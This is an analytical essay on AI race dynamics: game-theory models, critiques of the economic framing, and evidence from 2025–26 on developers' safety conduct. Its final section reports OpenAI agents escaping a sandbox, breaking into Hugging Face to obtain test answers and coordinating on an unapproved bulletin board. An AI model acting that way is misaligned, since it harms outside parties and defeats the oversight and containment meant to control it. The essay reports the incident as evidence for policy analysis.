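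In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. They recommend international agreements with inspections and penalties, and perhaps carefully designed threats to disrupt a rival's project. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens.

### When the view would be right

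Fear of their own deaths would be enough to make developers careful if the danger came in a few large steps that they could recognise in advance. A chief executive might well refuse a 10% chance of dying. But if hundreds of releases each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, each decision will look safe enough to the person making it.

Customer demand would give developers enough reason to be careful if catastrophic failures had the same causes as everyday ones, and if small accidents gave warning of large ones. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the models that make the fewest everyday mistakes also behave best in tests for dangerous behaviour. A strong link would make market pressure much more reassuring than it is now.

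The case for speed would be strongest if AI soon lowered death rates and waiting did little to make it safer. The argument that a country should move fast also requires a rival that will race regardless and a lead large enough to bring lasting control. Even if all these conditions held, they would justify taking more risk, but they wouldn't show that developers take the right precautions. It would be better evidence if a leading developer gave up months of its lead because of a small risk to outsiders, when no law or customer required it to.

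## The view that the economic framing misleads

Optimists and pessimists about developers' behaviour mostly argue about whether companies have enough incentive to be careful, and how to give them more. Other critics think this debate is misguided, or at least too narrow. Some of their objections, if right, mean that the economic framing gives bad advice, but most show only that its advice is incomplete.

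### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers may take too much risk because they misjudge the danger, even if they care about everyone it threatens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can act without the others. The most optimistic member then decides for everybody, so the group acts too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have brought rabbits to Australia. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting little harm.

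Suppose releasing an AI model would do the world $10 billion more harm than good. Several developers could release it, and each wants to do so only if the world would benefit. Their estimates of the net benefit are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $10 billion. A developer will release the model if its estimate is more than $10 billion too high. On a normal distribution, the probability *p* of this is 15.9%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* developers releases the model is

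P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The middle column of the table gives the results. In the last column, each developer also ignores $10 billion of the harm because it falls on other people, which raises *p* to 50%.

| Number of developers | Each counts all the harm | Each ignores $10 billion of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% |

Making the developers in the middle column pay for harm would achieve little, since they already take all of it into account. They need a better way to decide. If five developers held a majority vote and kept to the result, the chance of a release would fall from 58% to 3%. They could also pool their evidence, or each could allow for the curse when deciding alone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her estimate of an item's value, because she will win only if everyone else values it less. Similarly, a developer should ask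 what it would believe if all the others had decided against release. In one version of the model, each of four developers should release only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the curse to AI, because even developers who are trying to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, even agents who allow for it. But a developer can allow for it only if it recognises its situation. The curse is also weaker if developers make the same mistakes. If they all relied on the same research and made identical errors, the risk would stay at 16% however many developers there were.

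Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An employee who published evidence of danger against the wishes of everyone else at an AI company would likewise be acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote on whether to act could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg.

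A defender of the economic framing can reply that the errors are unlikely to be random. People whose fortunes depend on a release have a reason to believe it is safe. People who thought AI was too dangerous to build mostly didn't start AI companies, so a vote among developers would leave them out. The curse therefore adds a second cause of danger to the first and, as the table shows, the two together are worse than either alone.

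### Talk that helps start a race

What developers and governments believe about each other depends partly on what people tell them. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of an actual AI race and, separately, the risks of describing AI as a race. It also looks for alternative descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

The coordination problem between companies A and B shows how talk could start a race. Suppose A thinks B is 60% likely to be careful, then speeches about B's ambitions lower this to 40%. That is below the 50% threshold, so A now does better by hurrying. B had been planning to be careful, but it sees A hurry and does the same, which appears to prove the speeches right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference. Talk can also turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma if it convinces both sides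 that winning is worth far more than they had thought.

The main evidence concerns the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the idea of a Chinese threat to seek government contracts and looser regulation. According to a *New Yorker* report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

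China's most comprehensive AI plan, by contrast, doesn't mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state project would need to. Some Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still finds no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. But it warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

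It is harder to show that talk of a race has already had this effect. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the US government's AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and said this made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. The complaint fits the mechanism that critics describe, but it is one remark and doesn't show that China changed what it was building.

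The objection seriously weakens the argument that a country must hurry because its rival will hurry anyway, but it weakens the argument about companies much less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the US–China story who thinks a race to AGI does exist, mainly among companies based in the United States. Those companies would still compete for customers and investors if nobody called it a race. Even so, economic writers should be careful not to present mutual recklessness as the only equilibrium when the payoffs may allow a better one.

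### Who chose to race, and who gains

A payoff table begins with companies A and B already competing. It leaves out the decisions to found them, fund them and let them operate with few rules, so the race can look like something nobody chose.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) answers Amodei's September essay, which blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. Karpf agrees about the incentives but says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable. He also points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

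Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei proposed, for example, that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires them to be there and the government can impose heavy fines. He compares the AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there.

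In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter published the same day, Karpf calls for strict regulation by a government willing to act as the industry's adversary. He argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the best available reply to Karpf, though it doesn't mention him. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can make the world safer by taking part. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The proposal goes well beyond asking the public to trust the industry. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the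 field", so the race is partly the result of choices like his.

A law that slowed everyone equally would also tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write it, but it doesn't show that the law would be bad for the world. (Antitrust law raises a separate objection to competitors slowing down together.)

Karpf argues against a conclusion that people sometimes draw from the economic diagnosis, that well-meaning companies should design the way out because competition traps them. His criticism doesn't undermine the diagnosis itself, and he draws on it, since liability is one of the standard remedies for an externality.

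### What a single total hides

Economic arguments about AI risk usually combine everyone's gains and losses into one figure. Suppose a new AI system would bring $30 billion to customers in rich countries and cost people in poorer countries $20 billion. A planner who looked only at the net gain of $10 billion would approve it. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but approval doesn't require them to.

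Putting a price on lives causes a similar problem. US agencies typically value a life at $10 million, based on how much money Americans will give up to avoid small risks of death. People in poorer countries have less money to give up, so the same method would put a lower value on their lives.

Economists can partly correct this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. If a dollar matters twice as much to the losers in the example as to the winners, their $20 billion loss counts as $40 billion, and the project's losses exceed its gains by $10 billion. But choosing the weights is a moral decision, and so is leaving them out, because that treats every dollar alike.

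Another complaint is that focusing on future catastrophes draws attention away from harms already happening. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, contrast writers who emphasise catastrophic AGI with critical AI scholars, who emphasise present harms rooted in inequality. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the complaint directly, arguing that governments set up taskforces for advanced AI and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems, while workers' protections and limits on algorithmic surveillance depend on increasingly inadequate laws.

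Officials have limited time, so it is plausible that attention to future harms crowds out some attention to present ones. But the idea of an externality doesn't favour future harms. A company that uses AI to watch its workers, or that makes a tool for faking intimate images, also causes harm that falls on other people, and liability could apply in both cases.

President Biden's executive order on AI suggests that protections for the two concerns can also be lost together. The order covered civil rights, labour and discrimination as well as safety. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and his AI adviser David Sacks later defended the decision as necessary for competing with China. The idea of a race was used to justify removing both kinds of protection.

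These objections are reasons to report who gains and who loses alongside any total, and to count present harms too. They don't show that developers bear enough of the risk they create.

### Governments that are racing too

A government that is trying to win a race may not want to correct a market failure. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He writes that the only limits on either race are financial and physical.

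*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of an arms race to defeat regulation at home and weaken international agreements. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The unilateralist's curse can reappear among governments. If every developer obeys its national law, the country with the most favourable view of a risky project will be the most likely to allow it.

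There is some evidence that governments are not fully committed to racing. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the US government has not raced consistently. The government may also have listened to Nvidia, which had called the controls misguided. More hopefully, Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

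This objection refutes the common assumption that a government will fix a market failure once it is identified. It doesn't refute the economic framing as a whole, since Brandeis's race of laxity was between state governments and Coase never assumed that regulators would be wise. But there is no world government to fine countries that race.

### Risking people's lives without their consent

Unlike the objections so far, a rights-based objection denies that large enough benefits make a risk worth taking. It holds that nobody may expose other people to a serious chance of death without their agreement, and that paying them doesn't make it right.

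The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why a society should forbid any harmful act if the person responsible pays full compensation. Part of his answer was that allowing some acts would leave everyone afraid, even if they expected compensation. He also thought such a system would use people as means to others' ends.

Suppose a release adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, fair compensation would be $10,000 per person. A developer worth $500 billion could pay eight billion people only $62.50 each. But the objection to the economic framing would remain even if the developer could pay everyone in full and in advance, because a person who would refuse the $10,000 would still have had no choice. For the same reason, some people see a tax on dangerous activity as a licence to harm.

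The main difficulty with this view, as Nozick recognised, is that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Every driver slightly endangers strangers who never agreed to it, and if each of those strangers had a veto, nobody could drive. Requiring everyone's consent would also produce the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic of eight billion people could stop any project, however good.

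Defenders of the objection can reply that drivers impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits of driving, whereas a few AI companies would endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger in return. This difference explains why the AI case seems worse, but it doesn't settle how small a risk must be before consent becomes unnecessary.

A vote is the usual substitute for individual consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could start a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better, but leave the matter open. Amodei also writes in his September essay that society must have a say in how people use AI.

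Surveys give some idea of what people might choose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, to compare ways of regulating AI. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. These preferences about regulation don't show what risk of death anyone would accept.

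If the consent objection is right, a large enough benefit, or a high enough price, does not always justify the risk, and correcting the cost-benefit calculation cannot answer the objection. But the objection is compatible with the claim that developers are too willing to endanger others, and accepting it would usually require more caution than accepting the economic argument. A national vote would only partly satisfy the objection, because most of the people at risk live outside the countries where companies build the most capable models.

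## Can rivals who share the danger restrain themselves?

Some leaders of frontier AI developers say they would slow down if their competitors did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. If both men meant what they said, the race is a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer would keep going even if the others paused.

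Executives might say this even if it were false, so economists have tried to use the payoffs to work out which game the developers are playing.

### How the danger changes the game

*To regulate or not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model in which the same race can be either game. Less successful developers copy the strategies of more successful ones. In a simplified version, the prize is worth 1 and carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers each win half the time, so they average 0.5. A careless developer always beats a careful one, who gets nothing. The careless developer earns 1.5 in the time a careful one would need to win a single prize, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

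| Chance of disaster, *p* | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | The game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Both prefer to race |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 | Coordination problem |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33% and 67%. Carelessness still spreads when *p* is between 67% and 78%, because a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless does better by being careless.

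In this version, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so more danger eventually makes everyone careful. This reasoning does not cover a catastrophe that also kills the rival.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both. Suppose winning is worth 8 after costs, and a deployment by either player brings each an expected loss of 20. A player that deploys first gets −12, and one that lets its rival deploy gets −20. Deploying first is better by 8, and this would still be true if the expected loss were 200, because a player bears the same loss whichever of them deploys.

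The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The paper also argues that a smaller disaster would not scare the players into stopping, because the winner would still take everything.

But the loss cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. Let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. On average, the player loses 20*q* by waiting and a net 12 by deploying, so waiting is better if *q* is below 60%. If the expected loss from deployment were 200 instead of 20, waiting would be better at any *q* below 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore makes waiting more attractive, as long as the rival might wait too.

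*Strategic Preemption* contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their model starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a coordination problem once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Strategic Preemption* argues that this describes the time before a race begins, whereas its own players are already racing and treat the rival's acceleration as fixed. Treating it as fixed assumes that one side's restraint can't change what the other side does, which is the main question. The assumption may be accurate for some rivals.

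### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. The hazard, the rate at which a disaster may strike at a given moment if it has not struck yet, depends on how far the more advanced firm has progressed. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the danger lasts until both have stopped.

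A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as its profit growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose its own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The hazard rate starts at 5% a year and doubles annually, so it reaches 50% after 3.3 years. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because each knows that if it stops then, the other will have no reason to continue alone.

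So the frontier, meaning the highest capability any firm has reached, has a definite limit in every equilibrium, but the chance of a disaster before the firms reach that limit is 48%. Both firms would prefer to stop together after 2.3 years, when the chance is 25%, but if one stopped then, the other would gain by going on for another year. Transparency rules out an endless race here, but it leaves the firms with something like a prisoner's dilemma over the final year.

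Suppose news of a stop takes time to arrive. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, while the danger continues because its rival is still making progress. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a constant hazard rate of 100%. If their rates are read as yearly, that means a 63% chance of disaster within any one year, and endless racing becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 years. At a hazard rate of 60%, their formula puts the threshold at seven years. Rivals would almost certainly learn of a halt at a large AI company sooner than that, though proving that the halt was permanent would be harder.

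Low trust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops under any circumstances. In the example with the 100% hazard and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race forever |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
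| Above about 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. So little trust is enough because a disaster is nearly certain if they keep racing. If the hazard is 60% a year, each firm has to think the other is at least 38% likely to be rational before either will stop.

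Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help. If each firm thinks the other is only 8% likely to be rational, they can stop together when this news takes three years on average, but not when it takes one. With a one-year delay, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When news takes only three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

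These results also depend on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider AI models that stay dangerous after they are built. In that case, how quickly the hazard is rising determines whether a firm stops. A severe but steady hazard cannot stop the race, because the firms are exposed to it whether or not they stop and have little left to lose.

In the 2013 racing model, by contrast, information often made things worse, because it concerned a rival's capability and teams could not respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and they can respond. It can therefore be useful for firms to know what a rival is doing, even though it can be dangerous for them to know how capable it is. An inspector who wanted to reveal only what a company is doing would often have to measure its capability anyway, since the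 obvious way to check that it has slowed down is to see how capable its models are.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Real developers can also slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, studies pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. There is some danger whenever the capability frontier is above the threshold, and none otherwise.

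Suppose profits respond to progress at the same rates as before, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard above it is constant. Profits then grow by 12.5% a year if both firms keep to the threshold and by 25% if both race. So when the hazard is below 12.5% a year, both firms are better off racing. They would gain nothing by agreeing to slow down, and any danger the race poses to other people is purely an externality.

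A leading firm's own progress is worth 50% a year in profit growth, so if it halves its speed while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 25 percentage points of that growth. It will do this only if the hazard is above 25%. When the hazard is between 12.5% and 25%, the firms face a coordination problem, because each will slow down if it expects its rival to do the same and race if it expects its rival to race.

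| Hazard above the threshold | Safety rises at 50% of top speed | Safety rises at 80% of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Racing | Racing |
| 8% | Racing | Either |
| 20% | Either | Pacing |
| 30% | Pacing | Pacing |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth while they wait for it. A government therefore has a reason to fund this research even if it cannot restrain anyone directly.

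A firm may lose little by testing whether a rival will cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and starts racing again. Its total payoff is only about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed down. But if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader does better by racing on than by waiting for safety to catch up, even if its rival would have cooperated.

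Secrecy about unreleased models is another obstacle. If a firm can hide its progress for a fixed period, it can build a lead before its rival notices. By the paper's formula, with a discount rate of 30% a year and safety rising at half of top speed, the longest delay in detection that pacing can survive is about three months if the hazard is 13% a year, 14 months at 15%, and four and a half years at 20%. At 25% or more, pacing can survive a delay of any length.

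The paper suggests that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten the delay. This is a good argument for letting them in, but in this version of the model it is still a Nash equilibrium for both firms to race, however short the delay. Inspection can make pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace.

### How much of the race is about winning?

Gan tries to quantify the race with a larger model, in which three firms progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A firm that advances more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability.

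Let V be the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. If one of *N* firms speeds up by a month, it adds only V/*N* to the danger, because it accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. In return it gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, by getting its profits sooner. It also gains κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* through better odds of winning the commercial prize. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves those odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. Racing firms stop slowing down when the cost of speed equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

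V = *N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A common rule that binds every firm changes both sides of the calculation. All the firms arrive together, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize, and the industry counts the whole hazard. The best common pace is where

V = *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. Racing firms then refuse another month of delay unless it cuts the hazard by 8.25%, while firms under a common rule accept it for 0.25%. The model gives these probabilities of catastrophe, with a separate version for readers who think the danger is lower:

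| | High-risk version | Low-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 75% | 25% |
| Each firm counts all the hazard from its own research | 33% | About 8% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 12% | About 10% |
| A common rule binds all three | 6% | 4% |

In the high-risk version, the race takes 18 months without the common rule and 69 with it. Removing the contest for the prize slows the race far more than making firms count all the danger they create. In the low-risk version, making firms count the danger slows it slightly more. The two effects also multiply each other, because a firm that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to it.

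Restraint by one firm achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. More safety work also has a limited effect, because the firms respond by racing harder. If every firm raises its safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%, the risk is still 54%.

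In Gan's model, the risk in a race is 53% with two firms and 81% with four or five. Each new firm brings its own computing power. Gan compares his model with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. In that paper, as he describes it, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Gan's most unusual result is that open source could slow the race. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each firm's research would advance a frontier they all shared. Each would then bear the full hazard of its own work, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some research private. A delay of a few months would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without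 publishing their own. The result is therefore an argument about incentives, and a weak basis for recommending that anyone release a dangerous model.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrative. He then chose κ so that racing firms would spend 50% of their computing power on research. He therefore assumed a fast race and worked out what could explain it, which is partly why the contest explains a lot. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and the uncounted hazard would already make firms go faster than that. This 12% threshold is above the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, though those are not estimates for a full-speed race. The comparisons deserve more weight than the percentages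 themselves, especially the finding that one firm's restraint achieves far less than a common rule.

Even that finding depends on firms choosing their pace once, so they cannot slow down for a while to see whether a rival follows, or threaten to speed up if it doesn't. At the common-rule pace, each firm would gain by going faster, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, similar incentives become a coordination problem, provided the danger is large enough, because rivals can see a firm speed up and respond. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem therefore depends partly on things that companies and governments can change, such as how soon rivals would notice a firm speeding up. It also depends on the companies believing that the danger to their own profits is substantial. If they think it is small, better monitoring will not persuade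 them to slow down.

### How people behave in a staged race

All of these models assume that firms calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people played a simple online race for money. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In each round, players acting as companies chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round.

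The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. A test of players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The rules may explain part of this, because in a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win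 and carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group.

The finding in the paper's title is fragile. It came from an exploratory analysis done after these predictions had failed. In the most detailed statistical model, when both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to turn a 56% chance into about 63%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In two simpler models, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, but the difference was not significant.

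There is better evidence that people copied their rivals. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads when people can see it. But in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start.

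The experiment provides little evidence about whether a *shared* danger would restrain anyone, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. In a closer test, one player's setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and the experimenters would vary how soon each player could see the other's choice.

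## Does competition in practice lower safety?

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment raced for £2. Frontier developers race for far more, and their conduct in 2025 and 2026 includes both hurried tests and expensive delays. The race view depends on comparing this conduct with what the same company would have done without rivals, and evidence of that is much harder to find.

### Days instead of months

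In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its new models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester from the story, who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people who tested the o3 model complained of too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

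OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker, which is probably part of the explanation. GPT-4 is also a difficult baseline. OpenAI began testing it in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race, so the six months might show how OpenAI behaved when it had few rivals. But OpenAI had fewer customers waiting then and knew less about what such a model could do, which might also explain the longer testing.

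Other companies were slow to publish their results. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4 that summer. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the tests before people started using the models, though a late model card doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Safety teams inside companies have also sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers.

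A company with no competitors might have hurried too, like the developer in the externality example, because an early release brings in money sooner. Short testing is therefore fairly good evidence that developers take less care than outsiders would want, but weaker evidence that competition is the reason.

### What people in the industry say

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for an international slowdown. Signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

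These people know their companies from the inside, and staff of bitter rivals seldom agree in public, so their agreement is some evidence that the pressure is real. But a company can feel pressure without skipping a precaution because of it. Executives also benefit from this explanation, since it puts the blame on their rivals and leaves it to the government to act.

The timing of releases supports the claim that developers face competitive pressure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that four frontier developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a model typically loses about 57% of its share of usage in the 12 weeks after a rival releases a comparable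 one.

That figure exaggerates the damage from any single rival. Comparable models arrive more than once every two weeks, so the 12 weeks include the effects of several releases. An old model's share also falls by about 60% after its own developer releases the next one. In any case, companies can compete over launch dates without cutting safety. If a developer finishes its tests in January and launches in February to draw attention away from a rival, it gives up only the secrecy of its model.

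### Models held back

Developers have also given up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave access only to selected firms, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. These firms found and disclosed many more flaws than before, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

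Much of the benefit of holding Mythos back went to people with no connection to Anthropic, and pessimists say companies won't show that kind of restraint. But Anthropic seems to have been ahead of its rivals in the relevant ability, and in the 2013 racing model a developer with a large enough lead can be careful and still win. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held Mythos back if another company had already been selling something similar.

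Government action forced some other delays in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. These cases show that a government can hold back a developer's models, but they provide little evidence of what developers would choose to do themselves.

### OpenAI's pause

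OpenAI's decision to stop some of its own training is harder to explain with the race view. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face contained the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

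OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company also extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It acted partly because its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing down a model over such concerns.

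The pause was partial, as smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new safeguards did not prevent agents from escaping again in September, and OpenAI paused training a second time, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Four days after the second pause began, the company released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

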